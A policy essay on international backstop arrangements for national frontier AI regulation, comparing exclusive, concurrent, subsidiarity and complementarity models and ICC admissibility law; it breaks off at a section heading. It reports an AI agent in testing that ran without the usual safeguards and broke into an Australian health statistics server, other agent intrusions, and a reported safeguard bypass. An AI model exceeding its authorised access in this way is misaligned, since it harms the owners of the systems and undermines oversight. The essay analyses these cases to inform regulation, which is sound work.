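# International backstop arrangements for national frontier AI regulation

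## Frontier AI regulation today and the missing international layer

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, those whose misuse or malfunction could cause severe harm across borders. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as drafting a contract and searching a computer network for weaknesses. Governments that regulate developers, the companies or public bodies that train these models, do so under national law or, in the European Union, under EU law. No international organisation can step in when a government neglects this task. Under an international backstop, states would continue to regulate, and an international body would act only if a state failed to. Whether such an arrangement could work depends a good deal on who holds power over developers now and what governments have already agreed with each other.

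Two kinds of state have a stake in what a developer does. The host state has legal authority over the developer, normally because the developer has its headquarters there. An affected state is one that suffers, or could suffer, harm from a model developed elsewhere. A country can be both: the United States is the host state of OpenAI, and it would be an affected state if a Chinese model helped someone attack an American hospital. But most frontier developers are based in the United States and China, as Biometric Update notes in *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, so nearly every other country is mainly an affected state.

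A weak regulator in a host state is a problem for other countries because models spread easily across borders. A developer can train a model in one country, run it on servers in another and sell access everywhere. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model), or someone steals them, nobody can recall the copies. Harm can also occur before a model is released. In September 2026 the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, had reached nonpublic files on a government health statistics portal while still in testing, though a review found that it had not accessed sensitive personal data. Even a strict Australian law on AI products would have applied too late, because the system had not yet reached any customer.

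The host state also bears most of the burden of strict oversight, in delayed releases and lost business, while a good part of the benefit goes to people abroad. This weakens its incentive to regulate strictly, but only partly, because a dangerous model threatens its own hospitals and banks too. With river pollution, by contrast, the upstream country can ignore most of the damage. Still, a government can underrate a risk it shares with other countries, leaving them exposed to the consequences. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, points out that countries without large AI companies are building AI into public services and critical infrastructure but have no say over how developers build or release it.

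### Who can compel a developer to do what

Much AI oversight rests on agreement between a government and a company. Binding powers are scarcer. These are the main ones in late 2026:

| Authority and law | What it can compel | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, AI Act | Documents; access to evaluate a model; measures to reduce risk; restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
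| California, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | A published safety framework; reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | A published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| China, Interim Measures for generative AI services | A security assessment and an algorithm filing for public services that could sway opinion | Warnings, correction orders, suspension of the service |

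The European Commission has the strongest powers over frontier AI. Its power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules took effect. The heaviest duties fall on providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. These providers must test their models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can appoint outside experts to examine a model, including its source code. The rules apply to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, so the Commission can give orders to a Californian company on behalf of 27 countries, most of them affected states. However, a model that a developer uses only in-house and never offers in Europe largely falls outside the Act, as do systems that serve exclusively military, defence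 or national security purposes.

US federal policy relies on Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary process. In a comparison of national rules summarised by Biometric Update, Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University contrasts this process with the binding duties in California and the EU. The federal government can still intervene, however. In June 2026, a government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concern about a reported way to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. A host state can evidently stop a model quickly when it chooses to. But the directive aimed to restrict foreigners' access to the models, which is different from protecting them from harm the models might cause. The episode also raised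 questions about the evidence for the order and how anyone could have reviewed it.

California, New York and Illinois have written frontier AI laws. California's has been in force since January 2026 and relies mostly on disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if it does not. The law does not give the state power to stop a release, and it lets developers decide most of what their frameworks contain.

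Britain has unusual expertise in frontier AI but little legal power over it. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models by agreement with developers. The institute has no statutory powers, so it cannot demand access to a model or block its release.

China's 2023 measures apply to services that companies offer to the public on the mainland. They exempt research and development that does not reach that public, and they were motivated largely by concern about content. Their main target is therefore not the models that Chinese developers build for their own use or offer only abroad, even though such models could matter a great deal to other countries.

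A developer with users around the world thus answers to several authorities. As a rule, only the host state can send officers into the developer's offices or seize its computers. An affected state can close its market, but that hurts the developer only to the extent that it wants to sell there. Closing a market also does nothing about weights that are already public or an accident during training.

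### What exists between states

The only treaty in this field is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed on the first day, but it binds only those that ratify it. Article 3 excludes national defence and allows a party not to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, provided that it respects international law. The national security clause matters more for frontier AI than for software that sorts job applications, because a host state will want to treat a model's ability to find software flaws or help with weapons as a security matter. Article 3 also lets a party choose between applying the treaty's obligations directly to private companies and taking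 "other appropriate measures". A conference of the parties reviews how the treaty is working and can help settle disputes amicably, but it cannot give orders to a party's regulator.

The United Nations has two newer AI bodies, neither of which regulates anyone. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who assess existing research and write an annual report. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and next meets in May 2027. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), the Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States, which had asked for the recorded vote, and Paraguay voted against. The US representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". A body with powers over regulators would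 meet much more resistance, given that the most important host state objects even to a panel that summarises research.

The disagreement is not only between the United States and other countries, as a vote in late November 2026 showed. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions, approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, over the objections of the United States and the European Union (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). Russia proposed the draft, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors, and Brazil, India and China were among its supporters (72news.ru, *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте*, 2026). 72news.ru reported 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes, drawing on a UN press release, reported 47. The resolution would support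 the work of the Panel and the Dialogue and affirm the UN's role in discussing non-military AI. The EU had welcomed the Panel when the Assembly appointed it, so it is unlikely to have been objecting to the Panel itself in November. The full Assembly takes up the draft in December, but General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, launched on 21 September 2026 by Finland's president Alexander Stubb and Norway's prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre, is the text that comes nearest to proposing an international regulator. The full text, on the President of the Republic of Finland's website (2026), lists 22 names from 20 states and the European Commission. The signatories ask companies for safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", but do not say who would make the testing mandatory. They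 ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that is "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

An institution with those modest powers could call a meeting once a model passed a certain capability level, but the text does not specify what would happen if the host state attended and then took no action. As the Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out, the Call is not binding, sets up no agency and leaves the thresholds undefined.

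The leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya are among those who signed the Call. The United States, China, Britain and France are not on the list, though it remained open to others. In his speech to the General Assembly the day after the launch, Donald Trump rejected outright any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to the Xinhua report in the Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). France's absence is harder to explain, because President Emmanuel Macron called for closer cooperation in the same debate, and seven weeks later he hosted a declaration that credits the Call with laying the groundwork.

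Singapore went further than the Call on 26 September, when its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. He pointed to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, for technical standards, and to the International Atomic Energy Agency for verification. He said the obstacle is that countries do not trust one another over a technology they compete in, and suggested starting with comparable tests and cross-border incident reports. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration by Parliamentarians for Global Action urging the General Assembly to open negotiations. Biometric Update notes that such a convention would still have to settle whether to give an international body enforcement powers or leave enforcement to national governments. That choice would determine whether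 the convention is a backstop or ordinary cooperation.

Macron's declaration followed on 9 November 2026, signed by both governments and companies. Sources disagree on which governments signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and describes the statement as open to new endorsements. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The longer list may include late endorsements, or it may mix signatories with participants, since all three countries attended the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also counts Japan among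 the initial endorsers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI signed. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not, though the US Treasury secretary took part, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

The developers among the signatories promise to disclose known risks, to support independent evaluation where appropriate, and to build mechanisms for shutting a model down, including during training and internal use, which market rules such as the EU's mostly do not cover. Supervision stays at the national level, however. Safety standards are to be those that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, "under the oversight of those authorities". Governments recognise a need for legal frameworks that clarify who is responsible for harm that crosses borders. On incidents, they agree to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The Dutch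 version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the areas where results are urgent, but the Canadian version does not, a difference that would matter to any backstop.

Critics, including the French safety group CeSIA, objected that the declaration has no means of enforcement. Stanciuc noted that it also lacks shared risk limits. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content but that it "will never work" without regulators to follow it up. He may be too harsh about the reporting commitments, which could give affected states information they now lack. He is plainly right about enforcement, since the declaration is non-binding.

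Technical standards are moving faster than diplomacy. In July the ITU launched a focus group on identity and trust for AI agents, with the backing of 54 governments. The ITU group that writes security standards has increased its work items on agents from eight to 25 in a year. National regulators, or one day an international body, could measure developers against a common standard, but the standard would not settle who must follow it, who inspects, or what happens to those who fail. The next diplomatic event is the General Assembly's informal plenary on responsible AI, planned for 15 December 2026 to build political support for the May 2027 Dialogue.

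None of these arrangements can overrule a national regulator. The Council of Europe's convention leaves enforcement to its parties, the UN Panel issues reports, the Dialogue is a forum for discussion, and the Call and the Paris declaration are statements of intent. The UN Security Council could in principle order a state to act if the Council found a threat to international peace, but the United States and China can each veto such an order.

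### What an international backstop is

An international backstop is an arrangement in which states regulate frontier AI first and an international body acts only if they fail. The body would not license models or supervise developers from day to day. It would need an agreed way to establish that a host state had failed, whether by taking no measures, by taking them only for show, or by lacking the means to carry them out. It would also need powers to respond, which could range from issuing a public finding against the state to a step-in power, meaning the authority to take over a decision from the national regulator. States would have to accept those powers in advance, normally by treaty, so that a host state could not block their use by withholding consent later. The idea comes mainly from the International Criminal Court, which may take a case only if no state is genuinely dealing with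 it.

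## Who acts first: ways to divide responsibility

A treaty on frontier AI would have to settle who makes the decisions when a national regulator and an international body both take an interest in the same model. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told journalists in September 2026 that national action and global coordination are both necessary, according to Diena.lt's *Daugiau nei 20 šalių lyderiai ragina dirbtiniam intelektui nustatyti pasaulinius saugiklius*. Few governments would disagree, partly because he did not specify which should come first.

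### Four divisions of authority

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model in ten days. A safety test has just shown that the model can break into hospital computer systems with little human help, but the developer intends to release it anyway with a barely tested filter. The regulator in the developer's host state can legally block the release. Hospitals in many countries run the vulnerable software, and a treaty gives an international body some authority over frontier AI. What happens next depends on how the treaty divides authority between the regulator and the international body.

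Under exclusive international authority, only the international body may make decisions, and national agencies at most carry them out. The developer would need the body's permission and would presumably be refused, however lenient the regulator at home. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) include an "International Monopoly" among three possible regimes for AI, alongside non-proliferation and verification, and conclude that it is too soon to tell which is most feasible. Some proposals would make authority exclusive only for the largest models. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review several of these in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, including one by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil in which only a multinational consortium could develop models that take more than 10^24 computing operations to train. Exclusive authority removes the difference between strict and lenient countries,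 but it leaves nobody to correct the international body's mistakes, and states would have to give up control over some of their most valuable companies from the start.

Concurrent authority lets the regulator and the international body each act without waiting for the other. Either could block the hospital model, which is useful if one of them is negligent. But the regulator might approve the release with conditions on the same day that the international body forbids it, so the treaty needs a rule about whose order prevails. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, for instance, shared jurisdiction with national courts but could call on them to hand over a case. Two authorities can also both fail to act because each assumes that the other is dealing with the problem. Klein and Patrick (2024) expect AI governance to become a "regime complex", a collection of institutions with different functions,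 rather than a single organisation. That would be close to concurrent authority, though it would develop as institutions were added over time rather than by design.

Subsidiarity is the principle that a higher level should act only where lower levels cannot achieve the aim well enough. It is best known from the EU, where it limits what the EU may do in areas where it shares power with member states. Under this principle, the drafters of a frontier AI treaty would assign each task, such as writing test standards, tracking chips or approving releases, to the lowest level that can manage it. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* comes closest to a subsidiarity test for AI. It examines nine policy areas using four factors that give states a reason to cooperate: harm that crosses borders, companies' ability to shop around for lax rules, uneven capacity among governments, and the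 need for different countries' rules and systems to work together.

For the hospital model, the outcome would depend on what the drafters wrote years earlier. If they left release decisions to states, the international body could not stop the bad decision. If they gave those decisions to the body, an excellent national regulator would have no more say than an ineffective one.

Under complementarity, the national regulator handles each case first, and the international body may take over only if the regulator fails. If the regulator makes the developer fix the model, the international body does not intervene, even if it would have been stricter. The regulator fails if it ignores the test result, stages a review meant to clear the developer, or has nobody who can understand the result. The international body then takes over only that release, and the developer's next model starts with the national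 regulator again.

An international backstop applies the principle of complementarity to regulation. Complementarity is easily confused with subsidiarity because both favour the lower level, but subsidiarity assigns a task according to which level is generally suited to it, while complementarity depends on what a state did in a particular case. A treaty can use both. For example, an international body could write the test standards and leave states to apply them, taking over a case only when a state fails to do so.

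Its obvious weakness is that it can be slow. The International Criminal Court mostly deals with crimes already committed, so a slow decision about who takes the case does not cause the crime. With the hospital model, the body would have ten days to find out that the regulator had failed and act.

### The argument for a backstop

The argument for preferring complementarity to the other divisions has four premises:

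1. Harm from frontier AI crosses borders.
2. National regulators have the law, the access and the legitimacy needed to deal with developers.
3. Some national regulators will fail.
4. An outside body can notice the failure and correct it.

The case for an international backstop rests on four premises. The harm from a national regulator's failure must cross borders, since otherwise the failure would mostly be a matter for that country's own citizens. National regulators must have some advantage over an international body, or the body might as well act from the start. They must sometimes fail, or the body would have nothing to do. Finally, the body must be able to notice and correct a failure, or it would cost money and achieve nothing. Whether it can do so depends on the details of its tests, deadlines and powers, but the other three premises can be examined without them.

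Few people deny that the harm can cross borders. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2024) describes the dangerous capabilities of general-purpose systems as a source of global externalities, which are harms to people outside the country where the decision was made. A British frontier AI bill would need international scope for much the same reason, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*. Scholefield and colleagues add that competition between states could lead them to neglect safety, and that checking compliance will probably require cooperation because the supply chain for AI hardware is global.

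However, affected states may be able to protect themselves without an international body. In a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members make access to their combined markets conditional on testing before release and independent audits. A developer could hardly afford to lose all those customers, and the plan does not need Washington's or Beijing's consent. Affected states can also improve their own defences. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, advised Australian organisations to spend more on protecting their websites after OpenAI's agents got into several of them, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

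Both measures are worth taking whether or not a backstop exists. But a market condition can't prevent accidents in testing or control weights that anyone can download. Small countries outside the bloc would depend on its members to set conditions that suit them too. Better website security helps more against clumsy intrusions than against a model that finds previously unknown flaws. So the two measures reduce the number of cases that need a backstop, probably by a lot, but don't remove the need for one.

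The claim that national regulators have the law, access and legitimacy is more doubtful. The United States has access to most of the leading developers but little settled law. In June 2026, the Commerce Department made Anthropic restrict its newest models by using export controls, which were designed for other purposes. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) recount in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the White House reportedly also pressed OpenAI to limit its next release, and that officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider such "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary rule-making. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, complained in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody,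 including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a model approved.

A statute may not arrive soon either. Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, and after the November 2026 elections Democrats hold 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats.

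A backstop only requires national regulators to be better placed to act first than an international body, and they are. An improvised American order took two models offline. An international body would have no police or courts in the United States, so it would end up asking the same American officials for help. A national legislature can also turn improvised measures into law if voters insist, and Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development.

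A national regulator's legitimacy stops at the border. Australians cannot vote out an American president who makes reckless decisions about AI, as Americans can. This is a reason to have an international backstop, which would give affected countries some say through a body they helped create, though it would not fully solve the problem.

It seems almost certain that some regulators will fail, because there could be many of them and the work is hard. Even the United States, the richest host state, has had trouble. Ball wrote in mid-2026 that staff at its model-testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of a crisis over new models' hacking abilities, and unable even to communicate with other agencies. Senior officials had also fired the centre's new head within days of the appointment.

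A sceptic could reply that what looks like failure from abroad is often a different judgement about risk. Mint's opinion article *America should not imprison frontier AI* criticises the American government's handling of the June restrictions, but still holds that elected leaders should decide how much risk to tolerate. A country with few doctors might reasonably accept more risk from a model that gives medical advice than a country with many. If an international backstop body could treat every lenient decision as a failure, it would soon have exclusive authority in practice.

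The best way to meet this worry is to define failure so that it depends as little as possible on subjective judgment. Whether a regulator looked at a test result, had staff able to interpret it, or applied its own rules is a question of fact. The treaty could add a few minimum duties that every member has accepted to these tests. A state with weak rules would then pass if it applied them honestly and met the minimum, which will disappoint people who want high standards everywhere.

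However, a narrow definition would miss a regulator that does what its own law requires but ignores foreigners. Mint observes that during the June episode, the US government made clear that Americans' access to AI came before other people's. That priority concerned access rather than safety, but a regulator with similar priorities could clear the hospital model after checking only American hospitals. The backstop would catch this only if the minimum duties included considering harm abroad.

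### How existing proposals divide authority

Researchers usually sort proposals for international AI bodies by what the body would do. The review *International AI Institutions*, for example, distinguishes seven models with different functions. A body's function doesn't settle who acts first, because an inspectorate could start work on the first day or only after a national regulator had failed. Of the four proposals that follow, only one borrows complementarity directly.

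In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, Oscar Pearce argues that the Court's principle "could be readily embedded" in the enforcement of an AI treaty, which would save states from having to write rules on jurisdiction from scratch. The treaty he has in mind would limit the development of very powerful systems, perhaps by capping the computing power developers can use. He considers the agencies that oversee nuclear and chemical weapons an incomplete guide because private companies do most AI development. The Court is the leading example of international enforcement against parties other than states.

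He is concerned about a "Lax AI Regulation Loophole", in which a company develops a model unlawfully in one country and profits from it in another. National regulators may be able to review a company's activities in their own country, but it would be unreasonable to expect each of them to review its activities everywhere else.

Pearce acknowledges the comparison's weaknesses. The Court tries individuals, whereas an AI treaty would mostly bind companies. Its crimes, such as genocide, may well seem far worse than breaking a limit on AI development, and he thinks states are unlikely to put AI development under an international criminal court at all. Even with these caveats, "readily" seems too optimistic. The Court determines whether a state is investigating a crime that has already happened, but an AI regulator may have to assess a model that has not yet hurt anyone and then monitor it for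 years. This makes it much harder to tell when a state is dealing with the case.

Complementarity would not close the loophole on its own. If the lax country has no rule against what the company did, its regulator can truthfully say there was nothing to enforce. The treaty therefore has to oblige every member to apply a minimum standard. With such a standard, Pearce's idea would be the only true backstop among these proposals, but he offers no test for deciding when a state has failed and no design for the body that would apply the test.

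*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) also starts with national regulators. They would first require companies to notify them of large training runs, then to carry out risk assessments, and in time perhaps to get prior approval. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would develop common standards and check compliance. It would begin by comparing what companies publish with what they promised, then monitor chips remotely, and eventually perhaps inspect data centres. The agency would monitor companies and facilities, whereas a rival scheme by Robert Trager and colleagues would certify whole jurisdictions.

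The penalty would come from a separate Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. Belfield wants to prevent "compute havens", countries that attract developers with lax rules. He expects the threat to work because new chips make older ones uncompetitive within years or even months, so a state could not rely on a stockpile for long.

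This arrangement is only partly a backstop. A state loses its chip imports because it has failed, and it can regain them by complying. But the monitoring continues whether or not a regulator has failed, and nobody takes over a regulator's decision about a particular model. In the hospital example, the host state might find it harder to buy chips next year, but the model would still come out on schedule.

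The threat of cutting off chips is also weakest against the most important host states. The United States is one of the few countries that control the chip supply, so it is unclear who would cut it off. China is already under American export controls, and Belfield thinks an agency of US allies without China is more likely.

The "conditional AI safety treaty" that Scholefield and colleagues recommend comes close to a backstop but leaves ultimate responsibility for enforcement with states. Developers of models above a compute threshold would have to undergo audits, and AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models, would judge whether the risk was acceptable. The abstract describes an international network of these institutes "with authority to pause development", but in the detailed recommendations the institutes only determine that a model's risk is unacceptable, and member states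 then "should ensure its development is paused". An international institution might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states.

The recommendations do not cover the case where a state receives the institutes' finding but lets the training continue, which is when a backstop would be needed. Adding a deadline and a body that could act once it passed would fill this gap in the text. Getting states to agree to this would be much harder, because the treaty cannot be effective without both the United States and China, and it would ideally also cover military models.

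*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts international rules first. Superintelligence here means AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a limit that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 already exceeds. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need the coalition's approval and monitoring. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility. National police and intelligence services would help find the chips, but a state would not be the first to decide whether a large training run is acceptable.

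This arrangement is closer to exclusive authority than to a backstop, with the two largest host states in charge. If a state broke the rules, coalition members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go as far as disrupting its project. Scher and colleagues disagree with supporters of a backstop about how great the danger is. They believe that one developer anywhere could cause human extinction, and on that view it makes little sense to wait to find out whether a regulator fails. A backstop is better suited to severe risks that leave time for a second attempt.

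### Which state has to act first

A backstop can work only if it is clear which country's failure triggers it when the developer, the servers, the customers and the victims are in different countries. The break-in at the Australian health statistics portal shows how much this matters.

Early on 19 June 2026 Australian time (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent was researching medical spending and ran without the usual safeguards of public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run commands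 on the Medicare portal's server without an account or password. This let it read parts of internal program files and settings, list files, and create a small test file.

OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, during a review of billions of test and training runs. It first notified anyone in Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, by emailing an inbox where the public can report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email was sent. Kwon told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before giving notice. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, Information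 Age reports.

Four kinds of state could claim the first turn in such a case, or try to avoid it:

| State | Powers it would normally have | Position in the Medicare incident |
|---|---|---|
| Of the developer | Question staff, demand records, halt training or order changes to it | The United States, with direct reach over OpenAI |
| Of the data centre | Inspect the computers or shut them down | Wherever the agent's servers stood, perhaps also the United States |
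| Of deployment | Set conditions for sale or close the market | None, because OpenAI had not released the model |
| Of the victim | Secure its own systems, investigate, prosecute anyone it can reach | Australia, which did not know for 83 days |

Australia had the strongest reason to act but little power over OpenAI. It could repair the portal, examine whether OpenAI had broken Australian law, and question the company in public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear before the inquiry and sent Kwon in his place, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Australia is also far from the only affected country, since OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents did things nobody had intended. If each victim's state acted first, dozens of governments could be investigating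 the same training environment at once, most of them unable to change it.

The state that hosts the data centre can turn the machines off, which is a blunt but effective power. But it may know very little about what they are doing, because a developer can rent servers in a country where it has no researchers or managers. The developer can also move the work elsewhere quickly. Giving the host state the main responsibility would reward countries that ignore how their data centres are used, which is the compute haven problem Belfield describes.

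The first duty should therefore fall on the developer's state, because it can require changes to the company's own testing, where this incident began. OpenAI has since started to monitor models in real time during tests, and it alerted the government of New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. A regulator in the developer's state could have required both real-time monitoring and prompt alerts before the incident.

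Having the host state act first raises two difficulties. The host state has the most to lose from strict oversight, which is the reason for having a backstop. A company can also move its headquarters, so the treaty would have to assign the duty to the state that controls the company while it trains the model, regardless of where the company is registered.

The victim's state should have a right to prompt notice and a right to ask the developer's state to act. A formal request would let the international body check later what Australia asked for, when, and what the United States did about it. Domestic incident reporting is not enough. California's law, for example, has developers report to California authorities, not to the foreign government whose systems a model has entered. Australia is considering a mandatory reporting scheme, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome one. The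 news took nine days to travel within the Australian government, which suggests that the notice should also go to a named office with staff on duty.

A backstop would have changed nothing between 19 June and OpenAI's discovery of the break-in, because nobody outside the company had anything to act on. OpenAI says its search of old records for such incidents covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. No international body is likely to have that much money or access, so the treaty would have to require developers to search their own records and report what they find. This requirement could have saved up to a month in the Medicare case, from mid-August to 10 September.

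The choice of a lead state also affects how much an AI treaty can copy from the International Criminal Court. Genuine proceedings in any state with jurisdiction can keep a case out of the Court. If an AI treaty copied that rule unchanged, a thorough Australian inquiry would block the international body, even though Australia could not make OpenAI change its tests. Only action by a state that can compel the developer should block the international body. If the computers are in another country, that country should have to help. If it refuses, the lead state should still have to do what it can alone.

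## Has the state acted at all?

Once a treaty has settled which state acts first, the international body must determine whether that state is dealing with the problem. The easiest failure to establish is inaction, which means that no relevant national proceeding or measure exists, whatever the reason. The International Criminal Court (ICC) has ruled on inaction many times, and much of its reasoning applies to AI. But the drafters of an AI treaty would have to define what counts as a case, which ICC judges already roughly know.

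### How the ICC decides who takes a case

The Court's founding treaty, the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*, sets out the procedure in Articles 17 to 20. Under Article 17, the Court must turn a case away, or in legal terms find it "inadmissible", in four situations:

- A state with jurisdiction is investigating or prosecuting the case.
- Such a state has investigated the case and decided not to prosecute.
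- A court has already tried the person for the same conduct.
- The case is not serious enough.

The Court can still take a case that a state is investigating or has decided not to prosecute if the state is unwilling or unable to investigate or prosecute genuinely, for example because it wants to protect the suspect or because its courts have collapsed.

Article 18 applies early, often before the Prosecutor has named any suspects. When a member state refers a situation to the Court, or the Prosecutor opens an investigation independently, the Prosecutor must notify all member states and any other state that would normally have jurisdiction. A state then has a month to reply that it is investigating, and it can ask the Prosecutor to defer to it. The Prosecutor must defer unless a panel of judges, the Pre-Trial Chamber, authorises the international investigation. After deferring, the Prosecutor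 can ask for progress reports and reconsider after six months, or sooner if the state's willingness or ability to investigate changes significantly. The judges can also let the Prosecutor collect evidence that might otherwise disappear.

Under Article 19, the accused can challenge the admissibility of a specific case, and so can a state that is investigating it or has already done so. Each may normally do this only once, no later than the start of the trial. A challenge by a state suspends the Prosecutor's investigation until the judges decide. If the state wins, the Prosecutor can ask the judges to review their decision when new facts emerge.

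Article 20(3) bars the ICC from trying someone whom a national court has already tried for the same conduct, unless the national trial was meant to shield the accused or was biased and not a real attempt at justice.

An AI treaty could copy the notice to states, their right to claim a case, and the power to preserve evidence. It should not copy the automatic suspension unchanged. If a host state's challenge stopped the international body's work while the developer remained free to release the model, the challenge would mainly be a way to gain time. The ban on second trials also needs changing, because a developer can alter a model the day after a regulator clears it.

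### Why inaction comes first

In 2009, Germain Katanga, whom the ICC had charged over an attack at Bogoro in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, argued that his case was inadmissible. Congo had closed its own proceedings against him in October 2007 so that the ICC could try him, and it confirmed that nobody in the country was investigating him. Katanga maintained that the judges still had to find Congo unwilling or unable to investigate or prosecute him, and that it was neither.

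The ICC rejected Katanga's appeal in its *Judgment on the Appeal of Mr. Germain Katanga against the Oral Decision* (2009). It held that judges must first ask whether a state is investigating or prosecuting the case, or has investigated it and decided not to prosecute. They examine the state's willingness and ability only if the answer is yes. If the state has done nothing, the Court may take the case, provided it is serious enough.

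According to *The Judgment on the Katanga Admissibility Appeal* (2010), the trial judges had reached the same result by finding Congo unwilling, while the appeals judges relied on the plain language of Article 17. Under Article 17, the question is whether a state is unwilling or unable to carry out "the investigation", which presupposes that there is one. Starting with willingness would "put the cart before the horse". The appeals judges also reasoned that if Katanga were right, a state that was willing and able in theory but had no intention of prosecuting could keep the Court out forever.

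*Resources on PhD studies* (2009) objects to this last point, arguing that a state with no intention of prosecuting is surely unwilling. That is correct in ordinary English, but the judges' order of questions has a practical advantage. Congo, for example, wanted Katanga to stand trial and said it had not investigated the Bogoro attack because it lacked the capacity. The judges did not have to decide whether this was true, or whether to call it unwillingness or inability.

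An AI treaty would benefit even more from this shortcut. Accusing a government of protecting its leading AI company is a serious diplomatic step, and the government probably controls the documents that would prove it. Finding out whether a regulator has opened a file on a model is much easier. If nobody in the host state has looked at the model that can break into hospital computers, the international body can act without knowing whether the reason is lobbying, ideology or a shortage of staff.

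The Katanga judgment also allows a state to hand a case over voluntarily. The judges thought a state might even fulfil its duty to prosecute by doing so, though the Court can decline the case. A small country that hosts a large developer might want a similar option. The international body should also be able to refuse, or governments would send it decisions that are expensive or unpopular at home.

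### What counts as a step

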